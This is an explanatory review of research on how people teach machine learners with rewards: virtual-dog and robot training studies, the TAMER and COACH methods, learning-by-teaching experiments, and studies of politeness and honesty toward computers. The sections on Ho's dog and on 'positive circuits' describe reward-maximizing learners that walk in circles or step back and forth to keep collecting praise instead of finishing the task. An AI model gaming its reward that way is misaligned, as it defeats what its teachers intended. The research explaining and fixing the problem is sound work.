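People might give feedback differently if they know that the learner will use it. Knox, Glass and colleagues tested this with students who watched a program play Tetris. The students pressed one key to approve of a move and another to disapprove, and could press several times for emphasis. Twenty-seven students knew that the program was learning from them. Another 30 thought they were commenting on a recording, although the program was learning from them too.

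People who knew they were teaching gave feedback about as often as the other group, and the two groups' programs ended up playing about equally well. The data fitted "no difference" more than four times as well as they fitted the range of differences the researchers considered, which is stronger evidence of no difference than simply failing to find one. Some of the researchers had expected people who knew they were teaching to ease off once the program played reasonably well, while others had expected them to pay closer attention.

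The instructions may have hidden a difference, however. The researchers told students to press a key if the program had made a good or bad move, which left little room to decide how much feedback to give. In the next experiment, the researchers asked students to press a key only if they felt it was necessary, and students gave feedback less often. If both groups in the first experiment had been free to choose, the students who knew they were teaching might have behaved differently. The result also covers only how often people gave feedback and how well the program learned from it, so it cannot rule out changes in what they approved of.

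In that next experiment, some students taught a program that was designed to make worse moves whenever they gave feedback less often. The researchers thought misbehaviour might get attention, as it does in a classroom. Across all the students, the misbehaviour made no significant difference to the amount of feedback, and the programs learned less. The misbehaving program seemed to get more feedback only when the researchers left out everyone whose program had learned badly, and even then the difference was not statistically significant.

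Knox, Glass and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that misbehaviour makes teachers more attentive. But excluding people based on how well their program learned is risky, because the misbehaviour affected the learning. The successful teachers of a misbehaving program may have been more persistent people who would have given a lot of feedback to any program.

### Payment or comment?

A reward can work like payment, so that the learner behaves well to earn more, or like a comment, which tells the learner that it did the right thing. The two often lead to the same behaviour. For example, a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will probably sit again either way. In *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho found a situation in which they lead to different behaviour.

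Participants had to train a cartoon dog on a small grid to follow a path to a house without walking through a garden. After each step, they moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding and praise to a few treats. Ho recorded the slider's position as a number from −1 to +1. In the first experiment, each of the 24 steps came from a different dog, so participants were judging single steps rather than one dog's progress.

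Ho then added up the feedback for a six-step round trip up the path, through the garden and back to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants, with an average of +1.20. A dog trying to maximize its total reward would therefore do best to keep walking in circles, even though it would sometimes be scolded, because the rewards would stop if it went into the house.

Most participants understood that enough praise could make up for a scolding. When Ho asked them whether the dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises, or nothing at all, 92% thought the dog would accept or even prefer the mixture. But they did not use that knowledge when they gave feedback. Seventeen mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. Only one person gave feedback that would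 have suited a dog working to earn praise.

The pattern became weaker when people trained a single dog over several days. On the final day of one such experiment, 24 of 37 participants still gave more reward than punishment for the round trip. In a longer version, where the dog had already performed perfectly for seven days, 21 of 41 did so, and the average net reward was no longer clearly above zero. Many people give fewer rewards once a dog knows its task, so the dog also gains less reward by walking in circles.

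Ho's suggestion that teaching in this way is innate goes further than the evidence. Ho bases it on the first experiment, where experience with dogs or children made no clear difference, but with 39 participants, a moderate effect would be easy to miss. In the longest experiment, people who had trained dogs before reduced their rewards significantly more than people who had not, so practice may well matter.

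The most practical test had people train virtual dogs that actually learned. Some dogs treated feedback as an evaluation of their actions, while others tried to maximise their total reward. In one experiment, all 31 people who trained the simplest dog of the first kind got it to do the task perfectly at least once. So did 21 of the 30 people whose dog planned ahead to collect rewards, but only 2 of the 30 whose dog learned by trial and error and started with high estimates of reward everywhere.

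Some participants realized what was happening and said that the dog was trying to get more rewards out of them. They began to reward the steps along the way less. In that experiment, the dog always did what it had learned so far. In another, it moved at random 20% of the time, and most people kept giving the same feedback, probably because they could not tell whether a mistake was learned or random.

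Ho, Cushman and colleagues later published this line of work as *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. The conclusion in the title is based on how people train virtual dogs. Ho chose dogs because most people are familiar with them but do not credit them with sophisticated thinking. None of the experiments had a human learner or a learner that participants would have thought of as a robot.

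Some evidence suggests that people also treat punishment as a message when they punish other people. In experiments by Mott and Solomon (2025), participants thought that different kinds of punishment would teach people different things. When the person being punished misunderstood which kind it was, participants based their predictions about future behaviour on what that person believed. If participants had seen punishment only as something unpleasant, the misunderstanding should have mattered less. So people probably use feedback to communicate with other people as well as with machines. The difference may be in how the learner interprets it, since a child usually understands that "good girl" is a comment, while a standard reinforcement learner treats it as a reward to maximise.

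### How good feedback can teach the wrong thing

An invented example shows how this goes wrong. A software learner stands two steps from a goal, and the lesson ends when it gets there. The teacher gives +1 for every step forward and −0.5 for every step back. The learner is designed to maximise its total reward, but it multiplies each future reward by 0.9 for every step of delay, so a reward one step later counts for 90% of its value and a reward two steps later for 81%.

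If the learner walks straight to the goal, it gets two rewards:

1 + (0.9 × 1) = 1.9

If it keeps stepping forward and back, the rewards and punishments never stop:

1 − 0.45 + 0.81 − 0.36 + …

Each pair of steps, one forward and one back, is worth 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 when it begins. Each new pair counts for 81% as much as the one before it, so the whole series adds up to 0.55 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 2.9, which is more than 1.9. The software will therefore step back and forth forever, even though the teacher rewarded only right steps and punished only wrong ones.

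The problem gets worse as the software gives more weight to the future:

| Discount per step | Two steps to the goal | Stepping back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 25.4 |

The teacher could offer a larger reward for reaching the goal. With a discount of 0.9, a reward above about 2.1 for the last step would be enough. With a discount of 0.99, it would have to be about 25, and with no discounting, no reward would be large enough, because the rewards in the endless series add up without limit. The teacher could also punish backward steps more severely. At a discount of 0.9, a punishment of −0.75 would make the goal the better choice. But a teacher who thinks of feedback as comments has no reason to calculate these amounts, and someone who gives more reward than punishment is especially likely to get them wrong.

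Knox and Stone call this the problem of "positive circuits" and observed it when people on the internet taught a simulated robot to find its way through a maze of 30 squares. The more weight the software gave to future rewards, the less often the robot reached the goal. The robots that never reached it also received a larger share of positive feedback than the successful ones.

The researchers also built models of the feedback that 19 people had given while teaching the simulated car, and used them to train new software. When the software did not discount future rewards, it failed as badly as possible with all 19 models. But those people had originally taught software that ignored future rewards, so they could not see the car going back and forth and change their feedback in response. The maze experiment does not have this weakness, because people taught the same software that the researchers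 later judged. Many of them still could not stop the robot from going in circles.

### Taking feedback as a verdict

The simplest solution is to treat each piece of feedback as a complete judgment of the action just taken, as Knox and Stone's method TAMER does. It records the situation, the learner's action and the feedback that followed, allowing for people's reaction time. From these records it builds a model that predicts the teacher's feedback for any action. The learner then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback and ignores anything that might come later.

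In the example, TAMER predicts +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back. It chooses the step forward, makes the same comparison at the next position and reaches the goal. The endless series doesn't affect these choices because the software never adds up future rewards, which is the same as setting the discount factor to zero.

Software that learns from a person's praise can ignore future praise because the teacher has already considered the future. A person may praise a Tetris move that clears no lines now because it will help later, so adding up future praise as well would count that benefit twice. If a formula instead rewards only cleared lines, that move earns nothing, and the software has to learn that it will help later.

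The disadvantage is that the teacher has to do more of the work. TAMER learns which actions people approve of in which situations, but not what those actions are for. If someone blocks the usual path to the goal, TAMER may not be able to predict whether people would approve of the detour. Software that plans ahead could find another route if it has learned the goal's location from the teacher's rewards.

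Knox and Stone found a way to keep some planning by changing the maze so that a robot that reached the goal went straight back to the start and kept collecting rewards. In the two-step example, this would let the learner earn +1 on every step forever, which is worth 10 at a discount of 0.9. Stepping back and forth is still worth only 2.9, so going to the goal becomes the better choice. In the changed maze, robots did well at every discount Knox and Stone tried below 1, and those that gave more weight to the future were better at learning where the goal was, not just the steps that led to it. However, the software in that experiment could recalculate the value of the whole maze many times between steps. Programs that could update only nearby squares did worse, and they would be more realistic for a large task.

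### When an old lesson gets in the way

Feedback is useful only if the software can also accept later feedback that contradicts it. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this with a virtual dog on a row of four tiles. The dog started next to the door of its home, and participants had to teach it to walk home from every tile, so they first had to lure it away from the door and then teach it to walk back.

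The most successful dogs ignored future rewards and gave a lot of weight to the latest feedback. People trained these dogs successfully about half the time. When the dogs counted future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9, the success rate fell to between 22% and 25%, which fits the idea that people do not expect a learner to add up future rewards. But dogs modelled on Ho's comment-reading learner also ignored future rewards, and they succeeded only 26% to 33% of the time.

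The difference probably comes from how the dogs combined new feedback with earlier feedback. Suppose a participant gives a dog +1 three times for walking away from the door, then −1 for the same step. The successful kind of dog gave the newest feedback a weight of 90%, so its score for walking away would rise to almost +1 and then drop to about −0.8. A single punishment would reverse the lesson. One of the comment-reading dogs averaged all its feedback, so its score would still be +0.5. The other added up all its feedback, so its score would be +2.

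Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect learners to be predictable and easy to control from one moment to the next. Their task, unusually, required people to teach something and then undo it, so it exaggerates the harm done by a long memory. In Ho's task, where the right action never changed, the same kind of memory did little harm. Neither experiment shows that one kind of learner is always easiest to teach.

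People also weren't especially good teachers here. Even with the most suitable dog, they needed about 21 steps when they succeeded, while a teacher that knew exactly how the dog learned would have needed 11. Seeing in advance how each reward would change the dog's preferences saved them a step or two but did not make them succeed more often.

### The same step, praised and then punished

A piano teacher who praises a beginner for playing a tune slowly would not praise a concert pianist for it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people also judge a virtual dog's behavior against what it could do before. TAMER, however, assumes that a given action in a given situation deserves the same feedback every time.

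Participants watched a dog walk to a yellow square, which it was supposed to reach as quickly as possible without crossing the green ones. Some had a "bad" dog that walked straight across the green squares, some had an "alright" dog that took a detour, and some had a "good" dog that took the best route. After two rounds, every dog took the same detour. On a scale from −50 to +50, the average feedback for the first step of that detour was:

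| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the bad dog for a step that improved on its earlier behavior, but punished a better dog for the same step. Software that averages such feedback would mix up "better than before" with "not good enough any more".

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a method called COACH for feedback of this kind. It assumes that people compare an action with what the learner usually does:

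feedback = value of this action − average value of what the learner currently does

Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 2 points, the detour 5 and the best route 8. A dog that nearly always crosses the green squares deserves praise for taking the detour (5 − 2 = +3), but a dog that nearly always takes the best route deserves punishment for it (5 − 8 = −3). Once a dog always takes the best route, it deserves neither for doing so (8 − 8 = 0). This would explain why people stop praising a learner for something it has mastered.

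COACH raises the probability of an action after positive feedback and lowers it after negative feedback, without trying to predict the feedback. If the teacher gives no feedback, the probabilities don't change, so the teacher can safely stop praising a skill once the learner has it. Because people react with a delay, COACH applies the feedback to what the learner did a fraction of a second earlier. It can also spread a large reward over a longer series of actions.

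The method also copes with a generous teacher who adds the same bonus to every judgement in a given situation, because the bonus's effects on the probabilities cancel out on average. The learner still moves towards the actions that got the most praise, though the extra noise may slow it down. A teacher who is generous only about some actions, for example because they look cute, would still mislead it.

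People's feedback does not match the formula exactly. An "alright" dog that takes its usual detour does neither better nor worse than before, so its feedback should be zero. The average was −18.3, lower than for the good dog, though not significantly so. Participants may have lost patience with a dog that made the same mistake for the third time. The experiment clearly shows that earlier behaviour matters, but it gives less support to the particular sum COACH relies on.

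MacGlashan and colleagues then used COACH to train a small wheeled robot with a camera. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or hiding from it, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons, partly because it forgot what it had already learned.

They also constructed a case showing how this can happen. The robot was supposed to stay where it was whenever it saw a ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove off. TAMER had been predicting a large reward for staying, and the much smaller reward from a single press lowered that prediction below its prediction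 for driving forward. With COACH, any reward makes the action more likely, so a small reward cannot act as a punishment.

This is an advantage, but the trainer in these tests was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and used strategies that suited it. An ordinary owner might reward the robot at the wrong moment or keep changing standards, and the tests do not show how well COACH would learn from such training.

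### One scale, many meanings

People score differently even when they want to teach the same thing. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a card game in which the player has to find three cards that follow a rule for colour, shape, number and shading. Each board had only one solution. The robot did not learn during the game, but the participants knew their scores would help train it later.

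Nearly all the participants gave top marks when the robot found the solution. When it failed, they disagreed about what deserved partial credit. Nine considered only how many of the three correct cards the robot had picked, seven considered only how closely its cards followed the rule, and the other 20 considered both. All of these are reasonable ways to mark a wrong answer, but when Georgiou and colleagues simulated training with each person's way of scoring, some produced significantly better players than others. People who knew more about machine learning were not significantly better at training the robot.

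## Do people put in as much effort for a machine pupil?

Much of the research on effort comes from schools, where teachers sometimes have pupils teach each other. Explaining a subject can help the explainer learn it, sometimes more than studying alone would. Educators call this learning by teaching. The pupil mostly has to need help and respond to it, so software or a robot can take that role.

Effort in teaching can mean preparing the lesson, explaining it carefully, or persisting when the pupil makes mistakes, and a teacher may do one of these without the others. How much the teacher learns is a result of that effort rather than a measure of it. Word counts like those of Bennett and colleagues aren't enough to show how much effort someone made, since a long explanation can be careless.

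*Comparing a Robot Tutee to a Human Tutee in a Learning-By-Teaching Scenario* (Serholt, Ekström and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments with conflicting results about what helps the teacher learn. In one, the benefit came from recalling the material while preparing to teach it. In another, it came from talking with the pupil face to face, and preparation made no difference. In a third, people learned more biology if they watched their pupils take a test afterwards, and a follow-up with software pupils had a similar result.

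### Working harder for a software pupil

Chase, Chin and colleagues (2009), in *Teachable Agents and the Protégé Effect*, tested whether children work harder for a software pupil than for themselves. They used a program called Betty's Brain, in which a child designs a cartoon character and teaches it by drawing a map of causes and effects, such as a link from releasing heat to a lower body temperature. To answer a question, the program follows the links and highlights them, so the child can trace a wrong answer back to a wrong link.

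Sixty-two eighth-graders, aged about 13, used the program for two 50-minute lessons on how the body produces a fever. One group heard that the character was their pupil and that the map would teach it. The other group heard that the character represented themselves and that making the map would help them learn. Everyone could chat online with classmates or play a quiz game instead of working.

The children with a software pupil spent nearly twice as long reading the text about fever. They also changed their maps and tested them with quizzes more often:

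| Average per child | Had a software pupil | Worked for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Map changes, first day | 16.7 | 13.8 |
| Map changes, second day | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Quizzes, first day | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Quizzes, second day | 4.6 | 1.3 |

The gap in reading time was largest on the first day, when both groups used the same software and only the story about the character differed. This is the experiment's best evidence that believing in a pupil makes children work harder. Most of the gap in map changes appeared on the second day, when the software pupils answered the quiz questions from their maps and the other children answered for themselves. Children with a software pupil could then help it win only by improving its map, while the other children could do well without changing theirs.

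Another problem is that the children with software pupils came from two school classes and the others from two different classes. The groups had almost the same science grades beforehand, but classmates influence each other, and a few talkative children could have got much of a class chatting. The statistical tests treated every child as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

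Children with software pupils also did better on the harder questions in a test the next day, and the benefit was greatest for those with lower grades. By the second day, the maps of lower-achieving children with a software pupil gave the right answer to 28.5% of possible questions, compared with 9.9% for those who worked for themselves.

In a second experiment, 24 fifth-graders each worked alone with a researcher and said what they were thinking. After one round of the quiz game, they could prepare for a harder round or skip the preparation. Every child with a software pupil chose to prepare, compared with 64% of those without one. Among the children who prepared, those with a software pupil did so for 8.6 minutes on average and the others for 2.5 minutes.

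This extra persistence did not lead to more learning. On a scale from 0 to 2, children with a software pupil averaged 0.85 per test question and the others 0.95, which was not a significant difference. Chase and colleagues attributed this to the short session and a text written for older children. The extra time also had a practical cause. Again, only the software pupils depended on their maps, and the researchers had switched off the program's question-answering for the other children, who therefore had less to do with their maps.

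The children's comments suggest why they kept going. When a software pupil got an answer wrong, the child teaching it often shared the blame or apologised ("Poor Diokiki… I'm sorry, Diokiki"). The other children said much less about their own mistakes.

Chase and colleagues call the extra work the "protégé effect" and suggest three causes. Children can admit failure more easily if some of the blame falls on a pupil. The map shows them exactly how to improve the pupil's answers. They also feel responsible for the pupil. At least two of these causes could apply equally to a human pupil, and a child might well feel more responsible for a classmate than for a cartoon.

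Experiments on the protégé effect show that people will work for a machine pupil, but not that they will work as hard as they would for a person, because the experiments compare teaching a machine with studying for oneself. Suppose a child reads for four minutes to learn for themselves and eight minutes to teach a software pupil. The same child might read for six minutes, or twelve, to teach a classmate.

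### A robot and a younger child

Serholt and colleagues had children teach both a robot and a younger child, and knew of no earlier study that had made this comparison. Ten Swedish sixth-graders, aged 12 or 13, taught a maths game to Pepper, a humanoid robot, and to a third-grader. Half started with the robot, and the second session took place two days later. In the game, two players have four cards each, and each must play one so that the two cards add up to a target of at most 100. There are 16 possible pairs, so it helps to talk before playing a card.

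The sixth-graders enjoyed both sessions about equally, with average ratings of 4.7 out of 5 for the robot and 4.8 for the child, and thought both pupils had learned about the same amount. But they found it significantly easier to communicate and collaborate with the child. They needed more help from their maths teacher when they taught the robot. On a five-point scale where higher scores meant needing less help, they averaged 2.6 with the robot and 3.6 with the child. A second measure also showed them needing more help with the robot, but the difference was not significant.

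These are the children's own reports, and none of them measures effort. A child can enjoy a lesson without trying hard, and can need help because the pupil is difficult to talk to. Play lasted an average of 26 minutes 29 seconds with the robot and 24 minutes 20 seconds with the child. The difference was not significant, but with ten participants the study could easily have missed a real one. Playing time is also a poor measure of effort here, because every game had ten rounds and a robot that misunderstands speech makes each round longer.

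The maths teacher's heavy involvement in the sessions may also have mattered, because children may do less if an adult is there to step in. Serholt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which children aged six to eight gave other children more elaborate feedback on their writing when a robot ran the session than when an adult did. The pupil was a child in both cases, so effort can depend on who else is present as well as on who the pupil is.

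Another experiment in their review shows that teachers may not notice whether a machine is learning. Children aged seven to nine spent four sessions teaching a robot to write. They thought it made equally good progress whether or not its writing improved, but their own handwriting improved significantly only when the robot's did.

### When a human audience gets in the way

People may also do more for a human pupil and learn less themselves. Herberg, Levin and Saylor (2011), in *Social audiences can disrupt learning by teaching*, found signs of this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three poles and a stack of rings. The player moves the stack from the left pole to the right one, one ring at a time, without ever putting a larger ring on a smaller one.

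With three rings, this takes at least seven moves. Someone who understands why those moves work can use them to solve the puzzle with four rings. They move the top three rings to the middle pole (7 moves), the largest ring to the right pole (1 move), and the three smaller rings on top of it (7 moves), for a total of 15. The four-ring puzzle is therefore a good test of whether someone understood the three-ring puzzle or only remembers the moves.

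Participants first solved the three-ring puzzle. Then, as in the team's 2008 experiment, they silently demonstrated it to a photograph, this time of either a young man or a computer. Finally, the researchers took the photograph away and asked participants to solve the four-ring puzzle.

People again made more teaching gestures for the human. Among the 44 people in the first experiment of Vanderbilt University's *Demonstrating Actions*, those who taught the man pointed 5.3 times on average, and those who taught the computer pointed 1.9 times. But the people who had taught the man then needed significantly more moves to solve the four-ring puzzle. The researchers had expected them to need fewer, because they thought a human audience would make people reason more deeply about the task's goal.

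People who had taught the man may have needed more moves because they started badly. The best first move is to the right pole with three rings but to the middle pole with four, and fewer of them chose the right first move (64% against 82%, not a significant difference). In a second experiment, the researchers told all 40 people the best first move. Those who had taught the man no longer needed more moves, but they took longer. Both results fit the idea that they had understood the puzzle less well. However, the effect was significant for moves in one experiment and for time in the other, which is weaker evidence than finding the same effect twice.

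Herberg and colleagues think that pointing for a person uses up attention that could go to the structure of the puzzle, because the teacher has to keep track of what the learner knows to decide what to point at. People who pointed more took longer afterwards, by about two seconds per gesture. On average, people made about four more gestures for the man than for the computer, which would explain about nine seconds of the delay. A gap of about 19 seconds remained after the researchers allowed for pointing and other differences, so most of the delay must have another cause.

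In a third experiment, 22 people pointed whenever they heard a beep, with no audience, and another 22 solved the puzzle without interruption. Both groups did about equally well on the four-ring puzzle, so the interruption from pointing is probably not to blame. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that thinking about another person's knowledge is the cause. They also note that imagining a person from a photograph may be more tiring than teaching someone who is there.

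People may learn more from a conversation if they believe their partner is human. Chase and colleagues describe an experiment by Okita and colleagues in which adults discussed fever with a character in virtual reality. Everyone followed the same script, but people who believed that another person controlled the character learned more than those who believed it was a computer program. The participants were not exactly teaching, but the result fits Herberg and colleagues' suggestion that teachers need real interaction to make up for the extra work of thinking about a person.

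A silent human audience may also make people nervous. EdCentral's *The benefit of learning by teaching* describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues with 96 university students in China. The students prepared a short lesson on how nerve cells signal each other, then gave it to a camera, one student or a group of seven. The live audiences gave no feedback. Learning and the Brain's *“Teaching” Helps Students Learn*, which seems to describe the same experiment, reports that students who taught to the camera gave much more thorough explanations, remembered more an hour later and felt less stress.

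The students who spoke to a camera were imagining a human audience, so this is not evidence about machine pupils. People might feel similar relief when teaching a machine, but only if they don't feel judged by it.

### Language models as pupils

Betty's Brain can only answer questions about the links on its map. A chatbot is a more realistic pupil because it can ask its own questions and respond to explanations in ordinary language. In *Learning by Teaching* (2025), computer science students taught language models in four of their assignments. The study compared 49 to 80 of these students with 133 to 237 from earlier years, using only coursework that had stayed the same. The students who taught language models did significantly better on assignments and projects, but not on exams.

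The paper suggests that four assignments were too few to affect exam results. But the later students may also have had different help with their coursework, such as better AI tools, which could have improved their assignments and projects without changing their exam results. The comparison also measures students' performance rather than their effort, and nobody taught a human pupil.

*Chrysalis* (2025) compares learning from a language model with teaching one, so it can show which role suits students better, but not whether they put in as much effort for a machine pupil as for a human one. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that students work harder when they believe they are teaching "a peer or a teachable agent", but doesn't compare the two.

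Language models also usually know the subject already, and a student who realises this has less reason to explain it carefully. *Simulating Novice Students* addresses this by making a model unlearn material so that it can play a beginner and relearn it. The paper warns that students may give even a convincing beginner the answers instead of prompting it to reason.

Effort may also depend on how intelligent the pupil seems. *Teaching without learning*, a poster from Lund University, reports on 94 Swedish fifth- and sixth-graders who taught software pupils. Children who thought their pupil was more intelligent tended to show a stronger protégé effect (a correlation of .64, where 1 is perfect). However, children with a stronger protégé effect did not score higher on a knowledge test.

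The correlation does not show which came first. Children may work harder when their pupil seems intelligent, or they may come to think more highly of a pupil they have worked hard to teach. If the first explanation is right, people might put more effort into teaching a good chatbot than a simple program, at least until the chatbot seems too capable to need teaching.

### When learners think a person is reading their work

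Morris and Maes tested more directly whether people work harder for a human, although the participants in their coding tutorial were learning, not teaching. Among those who waited a minute for their AI-written feedback, participants who did not doubt that it came from a human teaching assistant spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial. Those told it came from an AI spent 741 seconds, about three and a half minutes less.

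The difference (p = .013) was significant by the usual threshold of .05, but not by the stricter threshold of .01 that the researchers had set because they were testing five outcomes. The people who thought a human was helping them also did not write significantly longer or more complex programs than the AI group, or run their code significantly more often. It is unclear what they gained from the extra time they spent.

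The comparison also leaves out the people who did not believe the assistant was human. They spent less time on the task than the AI group, and 26% of them said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups.

Morris and Maes' earlier pilot with 25 people found a much larger gap. On one part of the tutorial, people spent 18.9 minutes with the supposed human and 7.0 minutes with the AI. But the supposed human's feedback took about two minutes to arrive and the AI's took only a few seconds, so the label and the wait may both have had an effect. In the main experiment, a longer wait alone did not significantly increase the time people spent.

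These results make it plausible that people also try harder for a human pupil, but learners and teachers have different reasons to try. The learners were improving their own programs, and someone else's attention may have made the work feel more worthwhile. They did not report feeling more observed or judged by a human than by an AI, so pressure from being watched is a less likely explanation. A teacher works for someone else's benefit, so feeling responsible for the pupil may matter more, as may wages and deadlines if the teaching is paid labelling.

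## Are people more honest with a machine?

People may put in less effort for a machine but still be more honest with it, since most assume it has no feelings to hurt and won't think less of them. But honesty covers several kinds of behaviour, and dealing with a machine could make some of them more likely and others less likely.

Candour means saying what one thinks of someone's work. A teacher who tells a pupil that a dull essay is "a promising start" might tell a chatbot that a similar essay is dull. Truthful reporting means stating facts accurately even when a lie would benefit the speaker. An employee who would not invent a taxi fare when speaking to an accountant might enter one in an expenses form. Disclosure means revealing private facts. A patient who tells a nurse that he drinks "socially" might tell an app that he drinks every evening.

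The teacher, the employee and the patient all worry less about how a machine will react than about how a person will. This makes the teacher and the patient more honest but the employee less honest, so an experiment on one kind of honesty is a poor guide to the others.

### Are people polite to computers?

Reeves and Nass (1996) imagined phoning a reader of their book to ask about it. The reader would probably say it was fine, but might be less kind if somebody else called. Reeves and Nass argued that people follow the same rule with computers, and rate a computer more kindly when it asks about itself. This became a central example for the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory. According to the theory, people respond automatically to anything that behaves socially, for example by praising them, even when they know it is a machine. Reeves and Nass thought that human brains work this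 way because, until recently, only living creatures behaved socially. They expected the effect in everyone, regardless of experience with computers.

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested the rule on Stanford students in *Are people polite to computers?* A computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and then gave them a 12-question test. It told every student that eight answers were right and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer on adjectives such as "helpful" and "fair". Some did this on the same computer, some on an identical one in another room, and some on paper. The computer had no voice or face and never called itself "I", so the students had little reason to think of it as a person.

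Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, but without the paper group. The average ratings, on an index out of 10, were:

| | Rated on the same computer | Rated on another computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original (20 people) | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Repeat (132 people) | 5.7 | 5.7 |

In the original experiment, the students' answers also varied less when the computer asked about itself. Nass and colleagues took this as a sign of white lies, since honest opinions differ more than polite ones. Heyselaar found no such difference.

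The original study had only ten students in each group, so a few generous raters could have produced much of the gap. Heyselaar's study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. People may still be slightly polite to desktop computers, but Heyselaar's study would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the original.

If people had stopped being polite, though, their ratings on the same computer should have dropped towards 4.5. Instead, the ratings on the other computer were as high as the polite ratings in the original study. Perhaps the Dutch participants liked the tutorial better than the Stanford students did. Heyselaar also mentions that people now tend to assume all computers are connected, so they may have been polite on both. A group that filled in the form on paper could have helped to decide between these explanations, because they would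 have had no computer in front of them to be polite to.

Heyselaar attributes the effect mainly to novelty, since hardly anyone in the 1990s had seen a computer behave socially. Later experiments found the effect with a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, but not with a text chatbot in 2003 or with robots in 2021. Heyselaar classes the technologies that produced the effect as novel and the others as familiar. This explanation is not very convincing, because few people met robots in daily life in either 2016 or 2021, and Heyselaar did not measure how novel anyone found the desktop computer.

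The failed replication weakens the claim that people are automatically polite to every machine, but it doesn't show whether they are polite to chatbots. Chatbots call themselves "I", apologise and thank people, and Nass and colleagues deliberately kept such cues out of their experiment. Heyselaar expects people to stop responding socially to chatbots once they are used to them. That may happen, but chatbots differ from desktop computers in much more than novelty. A researcher could test whether people are polite to chatbots by having a chatbot ask half its users how good its answer was and asking the other half in a separate survey. The result would matter to developers who put rating buttons under a chatbot's replies.

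Neither experiment had a human tutor, so even the original result shows only that students were kinder about a computer when they answered on it than when they answered elsewhere. It doesn't show that they were as kind as they would have been to a person. Studies that did compare computers with people found differences. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people deferred more to an interviewer presented as human than to a computer interviewer, and tried harder to engage or appease it. An experiment with typed conversations in Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation* also challenged the idea that people treat computers and humans alike.

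### Kind comments on weak essays

*Performance-Feedback* (Benoît, Perry and Reuben, 2026) measured how much people soften criticism of each other. In an online experiment, 847 people in the UK each wrote a short essay about a picture. Other participants, the evaluators, each graded ten essays from 1 to 5. They earned 50p whenever their grade matched the most common grade from nine other evaluators, so they had a reason to grade carefully. The writers never saw these individual grades.

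Each evaluator then wrote a comment on one of the essays. Of the evaluators, 1,437 knew that the writer would read the comment, and 123 knew that it would stay confidential. A language model scored the tone of every comment from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). On essays graded 1 or 2, confidential comments averaged about −0.4 and shared ones about 0. Shared comments on essays graded 2 were about as positive as confidential comments on essays graded 3. There was no gap for grades of 4 and 5, presumably because evaluators had little criticism to soften.

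Benoît and colleagues call this a "kindness bias", but the instructions may explain some of it. They asked the confidential group to explain their grade and the other group to tell the writer how well they had done. People explaining a grade of 2 will mostly list faults, while those addressing the writer have room to add encouragement. This difference in instructions would also produce the biggest gap for the weakest essays, so the experiment may overestimate how far people hide their opinions.

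The writers seem to have partly seen through the kindness. After reading the comments, they tended to adjust their expectations toward the grade they could not see, but not far enough.

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with essays attributed to an AI. A repeat would need confidential comments as well as shared ones, because people may simply think less of AI writing. Suppose the tone of comments on weak essays came out as follows, with approximate real figures for human writers and invented ones for the AI:

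| | Confidential comment | Comment shared with the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Human writer | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| AI writer | −0.6 | −0.5 |

Evaluators' shared comments are harsher on the AI than on a human by 0.5. A lower opinion of the AI's work accounts for 0.2 of that. The other 0.3 is extra candour, because evaluators soften their comments by 0.4 for a human and by only 0.1 for an AI.

Without such an experiment, there is little evidence on whether people are more candid with AI. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), people considered an AI co-host that would ask them how a meeting was going. One participant expected to be more honest with it "because it's an inanimate being". This is only one person's prediction, and it concerns feedback on a meeting with human colleagues, not on the AI's own work. Someone might complain freely to a machine about other people but still be gentle when judging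 the machine itself. The extra praise that students gave a robot dog hints at this.

Most of the conversations in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* were blunt, but a terse request may not include any opinion of the AI's work. Only 0.9% of the conversations counted as rude.

### Ten tosses of a coin

The evidence is better for situations where lying pays, and it suggests that people are less honest with machines. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times, usually at home, and report the results. A table showed whether heads or tails would win on each toss, and every winning toss paid 2 Swiss francs (about $2). Nobody else could see the coin, so no one could prove that a student who claimed the full 20 francs was lying.

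Some students reported their coin tosses to an experimenter on a Skype call without video, and some typed them to an experimenter in Skype's chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. Everyone reported only "heads" or "tails" for each toss, and the researchers promised not to ask about the results.

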